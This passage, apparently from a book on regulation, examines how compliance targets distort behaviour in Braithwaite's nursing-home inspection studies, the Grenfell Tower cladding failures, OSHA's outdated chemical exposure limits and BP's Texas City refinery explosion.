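Another kind of ritualism is sticking to a set procedure, or *protocol*, when it makes the result worse. For example, inspectors might judge a home's activities by counting the residents who attend. The count may work well in a trial, because livelier activities attract more people. Once managers know about it, they can raise the number by wheeling in sleeping residents, which makes the activity worse for everybody else. Braithwaite and colleagues say managers will do this, but not how many homes did. They have firmer evidence about paperwork, since managers showed them records laid out to match the inspectors' protocols.

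Inspectors also had rituals. Until October 1990, American inspectors had to choose the residents they examined at random, partly so that their findings would withstand challenges from a company's lawyer. The researchers watched four nurses argue for 37 minutes over whether group therapy counted as physical therapy, so that they could draw a correct sample of 16 residents from 80. In Oklahoma, an inspector working out which residents were in his sample failed to notice a group asleep in front of their uneaten meals. Following up whatever looks wrong is a better way to find neglected residents than random sampling, which is the right method for estimating how common neglect is.

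The residents' committees that Australian regulators encouraged in the late 1980s could also become a formality. At one meeting, the chairwoman said the government required them to meet, but nobody ever spoke until afterwards. Valerie Braithwaite, who was observing, suggested that they talk about social events, and the chairwoman asked whether she should write that down in the book.

### Why 500 standards produced less agreement than 31

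An inspection system is *reliable* if two inspectors who visit the same home reach the same result. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, argued from the nursing-home evidence that making one part of the law more precise can make the whole body of law less reliable, even though precise rules leave less to judgement. They called this the *reliability paradox*.

In the United States, legislators and regulators repeatedly replaced one broad standard with two or more narrower ones. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards, and most states had added at least as many of their own. An inspection team was supposed to check about a thousand rules in a few days.

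Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so inspectors relied on a general sense of what a good home looks like. They walked round, talked to residents, read records and met to compare the problems they had found. They then searched the list for a rule under which to report each problem. The team leader ticked all the remaining standards as met, without reading them or asking whether anyone had collected evidence on them. A tick therefore often meant only that no one had thought of that rule.

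The result depended on how hard the team searched. Tying a resident to a chair without good reason might break the rules on restraint, following doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. One team might report it under one of these rules and another under all four. An inspector in Chicago explained that she could choose a rule the home had broken the year before, which would make it a repeat violation, or a minor rule, which would have no real consequences. A longer list of rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion. One team saw food problems that looked too serious to investigate before its report was due, so it marked every food standard as met and left the problems for a dietician. Two weeks later, the dietician found many of the same standards not met.

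Australia had 31 broad standards at the time, for example that a home should be "homelike". The inspectors had no fixed protocols, but they discussed every standard and listed the good and bad points they had found under each. If the discussion showed that they had no evidence on a standard, they went back to collect some. They also had to give the home's managers their reasons for each rating.

To compare such systems, researchers need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Two inspectors who tick nearly everything will agree on most standards even if neither has looked. The usual measure is kappa:

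κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of standards on which the inspectors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two inspectors check a home against 100 standards and each reports five failures, with only one failure in common. They agree on 92 standards, but they would have agreed on about 90.5 if each had picked five failures at random. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

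In Australia, kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was between 0.93 and 0.96 for homes' total scores. Even for whether a home was homelike, it was between 0.77 and 0.89. Braithwaite and colleagues describe agreement between American inspectors as extremely low.

An evaluation in New York shows how strict protocols can penalise a good inspector. The protocol required inspectors to judge from a resident's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector also watched staff treat the sore, saw that it was getting worse and reported poor care. The evaluators counted this as a departure from the protocol, and so as a cause of unreliability.

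The paradox may be partly an artefact of counting, because an inspector with 500 standards has 499 ways to report a problem under the wrong one, while an inspector with 31 has only 30. Braithwaite and colleagues accept this but reply that it is no comfort to an owner whom inspectors have treated inconsistently. They also concede that the finding may be wrong, because all the studies had design flaws and none had a large sample. The Australian ratings were consistent within a state but not necessarily between states.

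Two inspectors can also agree on a rating that is wrong, for instance when both forget to ask about pain. Australian inspectors judged that 94% of homes met the standard on keeping residents free of pain, yet the researchers believed they were seeing residents in needless pain whom the inspectors had missed.

### Who gains from another rule

Braithwaite and colleagues attribute the growth of the American rulebook to the interests of the people who shaped it. If a home fails a vague standard that a similar home nearby passes, its owner complains of unfair treatment, and the industry association asks for a more precise standard. Residents' advocates want this too, because they think vague standards are impossible to enforce. Lawyers are trained to distrust vague wording, and researchers want every inspector to measure things the same way.

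Scandals add to the pressure for new rules. Newspapers want a simple story with a culprit, campaign groups that have exposed a problem need to show their members a concrete result, and a new rule is often the easiest thing for a politician to offer. After reports of medication errors, for example, a minister can require nurses to fill in another form. The government usually doesn't fund extra inspection time, so inspectors check all the older rules a little less carefully, including those that campaigners won the year before.

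Regulators benefit because a completed form reassures the people above them. The head of the agency can show politicians that inspectors have held a home to account. To prove it, the inspectors ask the manager for documents, and the manager asks nurses and care assistants to produce them. Managers may dislike the work, but many prefer a definite list to an inspector who asks whether residents are content, because they can prepare for a list.

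Compliance burdens people who have little influence over the rules. Nurses spend time on records instead of residents. Small homes can't afford a specialist to complete the federal forms, and the researchers think this is one reason American homes became larger and more like institutions.

This account fits the American history, in which the number of standards began to grow again after an attempt to cut it in the late 1980s. It is still an interpretation by observers with strong views on how to regulate. They could not compare the rulebook with one written under different political pressures but otherwise in the same conditions.

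### A duty to keep improving

In Australia, the regulators rather than the nursing homes made the minimum their target. The officials who designed the country's 31 standards in 1987 meant to interpret them more strictly as homes improved. By 1994 their successors were treating the 31 as minimum standards and taking pride in the rising share of homes that complied. The industry had opposed stricter interpretation, and campaigners had turned to other issues.

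After 1997 an accreditation agency took over inspection. Homes now had to meet 44 "expected outcomes", and over time the agency put more weight on continuous improvement, which meant a home had to show evidence that its care was getting better even if it was already good enough. An inspector under the old system might ask residents whether staff respected their privacy, while one under the new system would also ask the manager for surveys of residents and relatives and check whether the share who were satisfied had gone up.

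This seems to have helped with pain. Managers began to bring in consultants who measured residents' pain on a standard scale, and they used the results to train staff to recognise and treat it. Braithwaite and colleagues considered the interest in continuous improvement to be the biggest change in Australian homes since the 1980s.

The duty to improve continuously also produced rituals. Homes listed the repair of a loose handrail as an improvement. One manager kept a list of improvements at the front of her notebook to show inspectors, and a second list at the back to save for their next visit. People told the researchers that some homes let something slip so that they could improve it later. One inspector who was running out of time said, "I need three continuous improvements on standard 4, standard 3", and would apparently have accepted any three.

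The agency could also improve its own figures. It aimed to have 94% of homes in compliance at any time, and in 2004–05 it reported 98.7% by counting homes that had failed an inspection and later returned to compliance. Inspectors generally didn't record a problem if the home fixed it before they left. After one visit, the researchers heard all three inspectors agree privately that the care was poor, but the inspectors then reported no failures to the managers and praised some of what they had seen. One nurse explained that inspectors were reluctant to report small failures because a home could lose its approval for new beds over a single one.

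Braithwaite and colleagues concluded that Australia's duty to improve was beginning to work but had a long way to go, and that much of the response was ritual. They credited professional pride for most of the progress. No regulator had punished a home merely for failing to improve, and the researchers doubted that courts would allow it, since closing an excellent home that had stopped improving might force its residents into a worse one. The Australian case therefore can't show what such a duty achieves when regulators enforce it.

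Australia reduced the average number of residents per room to 1.4, an improvement that was hard to fake. The government helped pay for building work and set targets for the reduction up to ten years ahead.

### How far the evidence goes

All this fieldwork is at least 20 years old, and the comparison of 500 standards with 31 was made around 1990. American states chose which inspections the researchers could watch, and Pennsylvania refused to take part, so the sample was not random. To guard against this, the researchers spent several weeks in Chicago watching every inspection there.

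The researchers also influenced some of what they saw. After one American inspection, John Braithwaite asked why a home had passed the medication standard when so many residents had received the wrong drugs. The inspectors realised that the 7.8% error rate was over the 5% limit and changed the result to a fail, and the manager told Braithwaite to go to another nursing home next time.

Countries did not get long or short rulebooks at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the contrast. American homes were larger than those in Australia and England and paid their aides worse, often less than a fast-food restaurant would. Their annual aide turnover was typically about 100 percent. Such a home might well have false records and poor care even with only 31 standards to meet.

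The evidence for claim A, that performance clusters at the legal minimum, is thin. Braithwaite and colleagues thought that American regulation, despite its ritual, had driven out most of the criminals and the very worst homes, so the minimum had raised the bottom of the industry. In their Australian survey, 70% of managers said their first inspection under the 1987 standards had encouraged them to improve care, and 3% said it had discouraged them. Managers may give answers that flatter themselves, but if minimum standards were making good homes complacent, more managers might have reported a loss of motivation.

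Later reports from Australia describe many homes below the minimum. In September 2019, The Conversation's *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* reported that 45 of the 72 homes run by Bupa, the country's largest provider, had failed health and safety standards. Inspectors judged that residents were at serious risk in 22 of them. Bupa had the worst record of any provider. Inspectors found the failures themselves, so at that point they were not treating a pass as proof of safety.

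A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, was already examining the whole sector by then, and it published its final report in 2021. In *A new model for regulating aged care* (2023), the campaign group Aged Care Crisis complained that the failures had been "glaringly obvious" before the commission revealed them, and said its members had warned around 2000 that the policies would not work. Sturmberg, Gainsford and colleagues, in *Systemic failures in nursing home care*, found a fragmented system with no evidence of leadership, which suggests that different standards alone would not have fixed it.

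The article *Health system regulation* comes closest to a later test of the argument about ritual. It reports that repeated failures in Australian nursing homes led to more documentation and more prescriptive rules, which damaged staff morale and worsened the shortage of workers. The earlier fieldwork would lead us to expect this pattern. But the article is a case study of one country, and a staff shortage can itself cause the failures that lead governments to write more rules.

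## Grenfell Tower: guidance used in place of the legal requirement

By 2017 English building law had moved away from detailed rules like the thousand or so that American nursing-home inspectors had to check. The regulations contained one sentence on fire spreading up the outside of a block of flats, and the government explained in a separate document how a builder might satisfy it. Robens and Cullen had both wanted more law of this kind, which sets an aim and lets firms choose how to meet it.

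On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council flats in west London, reached the outside wall, spread over the building within a few hours and killed 72 people. Fire could not travel far on the concrete tower until a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016, when contractors covered it with plastic-foam insulation and thin aluminium panels that had a plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), written by a panel under the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick after 312 days of hearings, explains how those materials came to be used.

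### One sentence of law and a long document

Under requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations, a building's external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", having regard to its height, use and position. The requirement sets an outcome, and what counts as adequate depends on the building. Residents of Grenfell Tower had instructions to stay in their flats if a fire broke out elsewhere in the block. That advice is safe only if fire does not spread between flats, so a wall that carries fire past many floors can't be adequate there.

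The government's statutory guidance on fire was Approved Document B. For a block with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground, it offered two ways of meeting B4(1):

- The builder could follow the advice on each part of the wall. The outer surface had to reach a rating called Class 0 or a European equivalent, the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", meaning that it hardly burns, and barriers had to close off the cavities.
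- The builder could have a laboratory build the whole wall at large scale and light a fire at its base. The wall failed if the temperature at the upper sensors rose by more than 600 °C for 30 seconds within about 15 minutes. A pass applied only to that exact combination of materials.

Like other statutory guidance, it was not compulsory, and following it did not guarantee that a builder met the law. But under section 7 of the Building Act 1984, a builder could show in court that they had followed the guidance as evidence of having met the law, and an opponent could use any departure from it as evidence of a breach.

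The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that this section had a greater effect than Parliament may have intended. Designers, contractors and building control officers began to treat the guidance as "a de facto prescriptive code" and stopped worrying about the requirement itself. Some may have wanted the legal protection, but the panel suspected that many more felt comfortable with definite rules. In the fourth volume of its report, the Inquiry added that many professionals were not competent to turn a general duty into a choice of materials. It thought people would inevitably treat guidance as a code when officials write it in prescriptive terms without clearly warning readers that following it may not be enough.

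This is evidence from witnesses and experts, and nobody surveyed the industry to find out how many designers thought this way. But it comes from people in several firms and public bodies, who had little reason to admit such a basic error.

### What Class 0 measured

Class 0 was based mainly on two small laboratory tests, which measured how flame spread across a material's surface and how much the material added to a fire. Officials defined it in a part of the guidance about room linings. One of them, Anthony Burd, could not explain to the Inquiry why the department had thought it suitable for the outside of a building.

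Testing the surface was unsuitable for aluminium panels filled with polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, because such a test mostly measures how the aluminium behaves. On a burning building, heat can reach the plastic through the edges and joints, and the panel then feeds the fire.

Earlier rules had dealt with this problem more directly, and officials weakened them in stages:

| Year | Rule or guidance on the cladding of tall buildings |
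|---|---|
| 1965 | Outside inner London, a combustible base was allowed only behind at least an eighth of an inch (3 mm) of non-combustible material |
| 1972 | A fire test replaced the fixed thickness, but laboratories had to test a surface together with whatever was bonded to it |
| 1985 | Guidance replaced the detailed rules, without the instruction to test the surface and core together |
| 1992 | Officials added a warning that combustible cladding might be dangerous even if its surface met the standard |
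| 2006 | Officials dropped the part of the warning about the surface standard |

The aluminium sheets on the Grenfell panels were half a millimetre thick, so the 1965 rule would have excluded them. This counts against the view that detailed rules are to blame for disasters and that broad duties are safer. The change to a broad duty in 1985 is not the whole explanation, though, because the rules had begun to loosen in 1972 under the old system.

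### What the department knew

The government department responsible for the guidance had many warnings. In December 1999 a parliamentary committee told it that it shouldn't take a fatal fire to make it act on cladding, and recommended replacing Class 0 with the large-scale test. In 2001 panels with the same kind of core as Grenfell's burned violently in a test for the department, which did not publish the result or find out how many buildings had such panels. By 2013 it knew that many in the industry did not understand Approved Document B. By February 2016 it knew that some in the industry feared builders were routinely using such panels on tall blocks in breach of the law.

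According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the department learned many times that Class 0 was the wrong standard for external panels, and "could and should" have removed it years earlier. The Inquiry blamed poor supervision of one relatively junior official, who had too much freedom over the guidance, and ministers' drive to cut regulation.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), the fire laboratory that advised the department, also contributed. BRE, which the government privatised in 1997, had recognised since 1991 that small tests could not show how a whole wall would burn, but it did not tell the department. Its reports on earlier cladding fires were so superficial that they gave officials the false impression that the rules were working.

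### Who relied on whose approval

Arconic made the panels, which builders could rivet on flat or, as at Grenfell, fold into hanging boxes called cassettes. From early 2005 Arconic had test data showing that the cassettes reacted to fire very dangerously and could not earn a European rating. In December 2014 a French laboratory rated the riveted panels Class C and the cassettes Class E. Arconic continued to tell British customers that the product was Class B.

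Customers could have sought an independent opinion from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that certifies building products. The BBA wrote in its 2008 certificate that the panel "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", although the tests it relied on were of a different product. It repeatedly asked Arconic for newer information, received none, and reissued the certificate anyway. The industry accepted BBA certificates largely without question.

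Celotex made most of the insulation, a foam that did not have the limited combustibility the guidance called for, so the company needed a pass in the large-scale test. In May 2014 it tested a wall with fire-resistant boards hidden in two critical places, and BRE, which ran the test, left the boards out of its report. Celotex then advertised the foam as acceptable on buildings above 18 metres. Kingspan, which made the rest of the insulation, relied for years on a 2005 test of an older version of its product. Walls with the newer version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008.

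The Inquiry found that "systematic dishonesty" by the manufacturers was one very significant reason why the tower had combustible cladding. It described the certifiers as incompetent and too willing to accommodate their customers. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, the certifiers had an incentive to be accommodating because the firms they judged were paying them. A national body, UKAS, accredited the certifiers, but it relied heavily on their candour and could do no more than suspend or withdraw accreditation.

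The firms working on the tower could still have caught the problem. The architect had wanted zinc panels, but the landlord became more and more concerned about cost, and the project switched to the aluminium ones largely because they were cheaper. Each firm then assumed that another was looking after fire safety:

| Organisation | Its part in the work | Whom it counted on |
|---|---|---|
| Studio E | Architect, responsible for the wall and its materials | Exova for a fire safety strategy, and Harley for detailed designs, which Studio E did not check |
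| Exova | Fire engineer | It never finished the strategy, and its draft contained no analysis of the wall |
| Rydon | Main contractor | Harley to point out design errors, though Rydon never asked it to assess the architect's work |
| Harley | Cladding contractor | The other firms and, in the end, building control |
| The council's building control department | Checked the plans against the law | The manufacturer's claim that the insulation suited tall buildings |

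The council's surveyor was overworked and poorly trained. He knew which type of panel the contractors would use but paid little or no attention to its BBA certificate. He never asked whether Exova had finished its strategy, or whether the wall Celotex had tested was the same as the one on the tower. Harley expected building control to catch any mistake, but building control accepted the manufacturer's claims.

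Celotex has maintained that it did not help choose the insulation and that those who chose it misused its sales literature. The Inquiry's findings about the designers partly support that defence, but they don't excuse the hidden boards.

### Below the guidance as well as the law

The Inquiry found in its first report, in 2019, that the finished walls broke requirement B4(1). David Campbell, a law professor who disagrees with much of the Inquiry's reasoning, also treats the breach as obvious in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*. Grenfell shows that people who believe a building complies may stop thinking about whether it is safe. Because the walls broke the requirement, the fire can't show that a building may meet the law and still burn.

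The wall did not follow the guidance either. According to the Inquiry, neither brand of insulation met the advice on combustible materials, and the plan for cavity barriers was incomplete. Most of the witnesses who worked on the design thought they had followed the part-by-part route to compliance, or did not know which route they had taken. The guidance was less clear about the cladding panels. Some lawyers and experts argued that its advice on insulation also covered the panels' plastic core, because it mentioned "filler material". The Inquiry disagreed, and on its reading the guidance restricted such panels on tall buildings only through the surface rating.

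Grenfell Tower gives little support to Claim A, that firms' performance clusters at the legal minimum. The tower was well below the minimum for fire safety but well above it for limiting heat loss. The engineers set an insulation target that they wrote would "far exceed" what the Building Regulations required, because they expected the standard to rise. According to Campbell, they judged that only plastic foam could reach the target within the thickness available. Exceeding the energy rule therefore helped to bring combustible insulation onto the building, although the panels did more than the insulation to spread the fire.

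The industry's attitude comes closer to claim A. If designers aim only to follow the guidance, it has become their compliance target, and their buildings will fall short of the law wherever the guidance does. At Grenfell, however, the designers did not meet even the guidance. If they had followed its advice on insulation, they could not have used the foam without a large-scale test of their own wall.

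Claim B, that effort goes into passing the check, fits the manufacturers very well. Celotex redesigned a test, and Kingspan worked on the wording of its certificates. The claim does not fit the firms on the project, which made little effort of any kind. Exova never finished its fire safety strategy and Rydon never asked anyone to check the design, whereas nursing-home staff who wrote up care plans for inspectors at least carried out a procedure.

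The evidence is strongest for claim C, that outsiders take a pass as proof of safety. Many in the industry believed that a panel with a Class 0 surface was safe on any building, and that any wall which passed the large-scale test met the legal requirement. The London Fire Brigade had long assumed that the regulations would prevent the kind of wall fires seen abroad. After a fatal fire at another tower, Lakanal House, in 2009, senior officers recognised that they could not count on every building to comply, but nobody seems to have thought of training firefighters for the consequences.

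Even an honest pass in the large-scale test might not have been enough. The Inquiry found no sign that anyone had considered whether the fire spread it allowed was compatible with telling residents to stay in their flats.

Two details complicate the case for claim C. The department had been told that the standard was wrong and did nothing, so it was not misled by a pass. Some people on the project also trusted a check without looking at its result. The building control surveyor barely considered the panel's certificate, and Harley relied on an approval that the council had not yet given.

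The Grenfell inquiry alone can't show how common the failing was, but officials examined other buildings after it began. Campbell cites National Audit Office figures from 2024 showing that 503 buildings had cladding of the same general type as Grenfell's, and that between 9,000 and 12,000 buildings over 11 metres tall had dangerous cladding of some kind. Grenfell's dangerous cladding was therefore far from unusual. The figures don't show how many designers had misread the guidance, how many had believed a false certificate and how many had checked nothing.

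### Did the Inquiry treat different failings alike?

Campbell argues that the Inquiry did not distinguish enough between kinds of non-compliance. He compares Celotex's hiding of the boards in the fire test, which he agrees may have been a serious crime, with the way it reported how well the foam kept in heat. The relevant standard required at least ten measurements, with at least one every 24 hours. Celotex took several a day, reported the best and made sure the BBA did not find out about the rest.

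The Inquiry treated this second practice, the selective reporting of results, as part of a culture of breaking the rules. Campbell calls it "creative compliance", because the standard set a minimum number of results and did not forbid firms to choose among them. As with the carmakers, the distinction affects the remedy, because the answer to selective reporting is a better-written standard rather than a prosecution. Still, Celotex tried to keep the BBA from finding the other results, which suggests it knew the BBA would have cared about them.

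Campbell also thinks the Inquiry was harsh on private companies and lenient towards public bodies. His best example is BRE. The Inquiry found that the BRE manager in charge of the test knew about the hidden boards, but it attributed his conduct largely to a lack of training, while it called Celotex dishonest. Campbell is right that these descriptions are hard to reconcile. His general charge of leniency is less convincing, because the Inquiry mainly concluded that the fire followed decades of failure by central government and others in positions of responsibility. It also found the council's building control department considerably responsible for the dangerous state of the tower.

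His third complaint is that the Inquiry almost ignored climate policy, which created the demand for cladding on thousands of towers. Energy rules explain why so many landlords wanted insulation, but not why the department left Class 0 in its fire guidance for so long after it knew the standard was inadequate.

Campbell describes the companies' main failure as "literal compliance", meaning that they followed the wording of the guidance and ignored its purpose. This is too generous to the people who built the Grenfell wall, because the insulation did not comply with the wording either.

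The Inquiry had no power to decide whether anyone had broken the criminal law. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police said they expected to send files to prosecutors that September, with decisions on charges in the summer of 2027.

### Three different remedies

Soon after the fire, the government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive, to review the building rules. Her final report, *Building a Safer Future* (2018), described an industry in a "race to the bottom". It said that people did not read the guidance or misunderstood it, that they put speed and cost first, and that responsibilities were unclear. Hackitt wanted to keep broad duties and make named people prove to a stronger regulator, at fixed stages, that a tall residential building was safe. This is close to the safety case Cullen had proposed for oil platforms.

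Hackitt did not recommend a ban on combustible cladding, which angered many politicians and survivors. Later in 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. It has since prohibited panels with cores like those used at Grenfell on buildings of any height. In March 2025 it deleted the British fire classes, including Class 0, from Approved Document B.

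The Inquiry proposed a complete overhaul of Approved Document B, a review of it at least once a year, and guidance so cautious that anyone who followed it could be highly confident of meeting the law. These changes are meant to make the guidance a safe target, on the assumption that many designers will go on treating it as one.

The three remedies depend on different views of the industry. Hackitt's works if designers can make a sound argument for their own building and the regulator can judge it. A ban requires much less skill from either, but it has a height cut-off, and a developer can stop a block at 17.9 metres just as a company can set a lease at 89.9%. Comparing the heights of new blocks before and after the ban could show whether developers do this.

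### What has changed by 2026

Parliament put much of Hackitt's plan into the Building Safety Act 2022. The Act created a Building Safety Regulator, at first within the Health and Safety Executive. Developers of residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall can no longer choose who checks their work. They need the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. Those who run existing tall blocks must assess the risks of fire and structural failure and show how they manage them.

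Developers complained in 2024 and 2025 that approvals took far longer than the regulator's targets. The regulator replied that many applications did not show how the building would meet the regulations. If so, designers still found it hard to justify their designs against the legal requirement itself, although a new regulator that was short of staff and unclear about what it wanted would also have caused delays.

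The government accepted all 58 recommendations from the Inquiry's second phase. The first annual report on them, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026), lists 12 recommendations as complete out of 61, which include some from the first phase. The ministry expected to close 70% by the end of 2026. The regulator became a separate body on 27 January 2026, and an expert panel was helping it review all the statutory guidance on buildings, with an interim report due that spring. The ministry also published plans for stricter control of construction products, including a general safety requirement for those that no rule yet covers.

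Most of the ministry's evidence of progress is about activity. In the past year, local regulators issued 124% more formal notices and carried out 140% more inspections than the year before. By the end of 2025, work to remove or replace dangerous cladding had finished on 1,475 buildings and begun on almost 700 more. If the National Audit Office is right that 9,000 to 12,000 buildings are affected, work had finished on between an eighth and a sixth of them eight and a half years after the fire. Those buildings are safer mainly because the materials have been replaced.

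It is harder to tell whether designers now think about fire instead of looking for a paragraph of guidance to satisfy. Inspections and training courses can increase without changing how people choose materials. A better test, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, would be for independent engineers to open up a random sample of new walls and compare what they find with the approved plans.

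## Workplace safety: outdated limits and plants that met their targets

British officials kept Class 0 in their fire guidance for years after learning it was the wrong standard for cladding. The United States similarly still has hundreds of workplace limits that the agency enforcing them acknowledges on its website are outdated.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets *permissible exposure limits*, which cap the amount of a chemical in the air that workers breathe, usually as an average over an eight-hour shift. OSHA calls many of its limits "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health". Most date from just after the 1970 Act that created the agency, when OSHA adopted existing federal standards to get started quickly. Most of those standards came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private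 scientific association. The Federal Advisory Council on Occupational Safety and Health (FACOSH) complained in its *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor on the Adoption* (2019) that the limits had not changed since 29 May 1971.

ACGIH kept revising its list, and a federal research institute, NIOSH, publishes recommendations of its own. In 2013 OSHA put these figures next to its legal limits in a set of online tables. The trade-press article EHS Today's *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't Protect Workers* picked out two solvents:

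| Parts per million in air | Legal limit | NIOSH recommendation | ACGIH recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene (paints, glues) | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Acetonitrile (laboratories, drug-making) | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A paint shop where the air averages 150 parts per million of toluene is 25% below the legal limit but at seven and a half times the limit ACGIH recommends. The average American paper mill discharges 38% of the BOD its permit allows. A paint shop that kept toluene to 38% of the legal limit would still have nearly four times as much in the air as ACGIH recommends.

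ACGIH considers only health when it sets its limits, and it does not think governments should adopt them as law without also weighing cost and technical feasibility. So the tenfold gap for toluene doesn't prove that the legal limit should be 20. But OSHA itself believes that legal exposures above some of the alternative limits may be hazardous.

### Why the limits stayed where they were

In 1989, OSHA tried to fix the problem all at once by reviewing 428 substances in a single rule. According to OSHA (1993), it left the limits for 51 of them unchanged and raised one, so the other 376 received a stricter limit or their first. OSHA usually wrote a separate standard for each substance, and it had issued only 24 of those before 1989, according to ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a law-report summary. At that pace, covering 376 substances would have taken nearly three centuries.

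Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued. According to Judge Fay, they challenged both the use of a single procedure for so many substances and OSHA's findings on particular ones. On 7 July 1992 the federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, holding that OSHA had not supported its findings with enough evidence for each substance. The court dismissed much of the agency's reasoning as "mere conclusory statements" (Eleventh Circuit, 1992). The AFL-CIO's safety specialist told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme, because it also removed limits nobody had disputed. OSHA has enforced the older limits again since March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

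OSHA has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances since 1970. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA asked the public for a better approach. According to ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills*, OSHA's head, David Michaels, had described the stricter figures in the online tables as "strictly informational and enforcement neutral". Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, but Michaels played down the idea that OSHA would often use that duty to enforce the stricter figures.

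These limits became outdated mainly because changing one takes so much evidence and time, not because firms aimed at them. Some firms did go to court to stop the update. The burden of changing a limit protects employers from arbitrary rules, and the union accepted part of the court's reasoning. It also means that an employer who treats the limit as a compliance target is probably aiming for a level based on the scientific judgement of 1968.

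### Do employers aim at the legal limit?

Some companies clearly don't stop at the legal limits. OSHA notes that many large companies have felt obliged to add stricter internal limits. ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports a survey of ISHN subscribers in which 85% of safety staff used OSHA's limits, 35% used ACGIH's and 24% used their own company's, which were almost always stricter than the law. Many used more than one. Since at most 59% used ACGIH's limits or their company's own, at least 41% used neither.

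Subscribers to a safety magazine probably care more about safety than the average employer, so the true share may be higher. The survey also asked which limits people used, and a hygienist who checks against the legal limit may work in a plant with very clean air.

Air measurements would be better evidence for claim A, that performance clusters at the legal minimum. When OSHA wrote the 1989 rule, it estimated that about 4.5 million workers were exposed above the new limits. Many employers therefore had not reached the stricter levels voluntarily, but the estimate doesn't show whether they were just inside the old limits, far inside them or over them. A 1982 federal survey of about 4,500 businesses estimated how many people were exposed to hazardous substances, but not how much of each they breathed.

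*OSHA Feasibility Regulatory Analyses* describes a more promising source, a database of air samples that OSHA hygienists have taken during inspections since 1979. Because employers don't take these samples, they can't write down a passing figure, as Gujarat's auditors did. A researcher could look for bunching just below the toluene limit of 200 parts per million. But inspectors often visit because of a complaint or an accident, so the samples over-represent bad workplaces. A manager may also open the windows while the inspector is there.

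### The refinery with a third of the usual injuries

A workplace can also look safe because the company measures the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005 a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that workers restarting one of the units had pumped liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed through a vent that BP had never connected to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. Everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system.

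Before the explosion, the refinery's injury rate was one third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers reported their "best ever" rate to a visiting senior executive. The rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. It excludes deaths, and three workers died at the refinery in 2004.

Injury rates mostly reflect *personal safety*, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and similar events that usually hurt one person. *Process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, was getting worse at Texas City. Leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for equipment availability.

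Ordinary injuries can fall while the total expected number of injuries rises. In a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers, 20 have ordinary injuries in the first year, and there is a 1-in-50 chance of an explosion that would injure 100. The expected number of injuries is 20 + 2 = 22. A campaign on seat belts and handrails then cuts ordinary injuries to 14, but neglected maintenance raises the chance of an explosion to 1 in 10, so the expected number rises to 14 + 10 = 24. In nine years out of ten there is no explosion, and managers see only a 30% fall in injuries.

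In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in BP's bonus scheme for the site was the injury rate, the less informative number. It accounted for 10% of the bonus, while cost targets accounted for 50%. The refinery also tracked the share of process-safety repairs and other corrective actions that staff finished on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, below the target of 90%. The process safety manager said it had fallen since BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. Budget cuts and staff turnover could also explain a drop at a single site, but the timing fits his account.

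A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. But consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The site's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

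BP then appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to review all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, and noted that other companies also relied on injury rates. The panel was concerned that BP's safety audits focused on compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place.

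### Below the minimum again

BP's Texas City refinery was breaking safety rules when it exploded. OSHA later found 301 wilful violations, meaning that BP had disregarded the rules intentionally or with plain indifference, and BP paid a $21 million fine. BP's own auditors had reported in 2004 that the engineering calculations for many pressure-relief valves did not exist, a gap that managers had known about for around ten years. Like Grenfell Tower, the refinery was below the legal minimum, so it is poor evidence for claim A. Its injury rate looked good, but the rate was a company target, since no law sets a maximum number of injuries.

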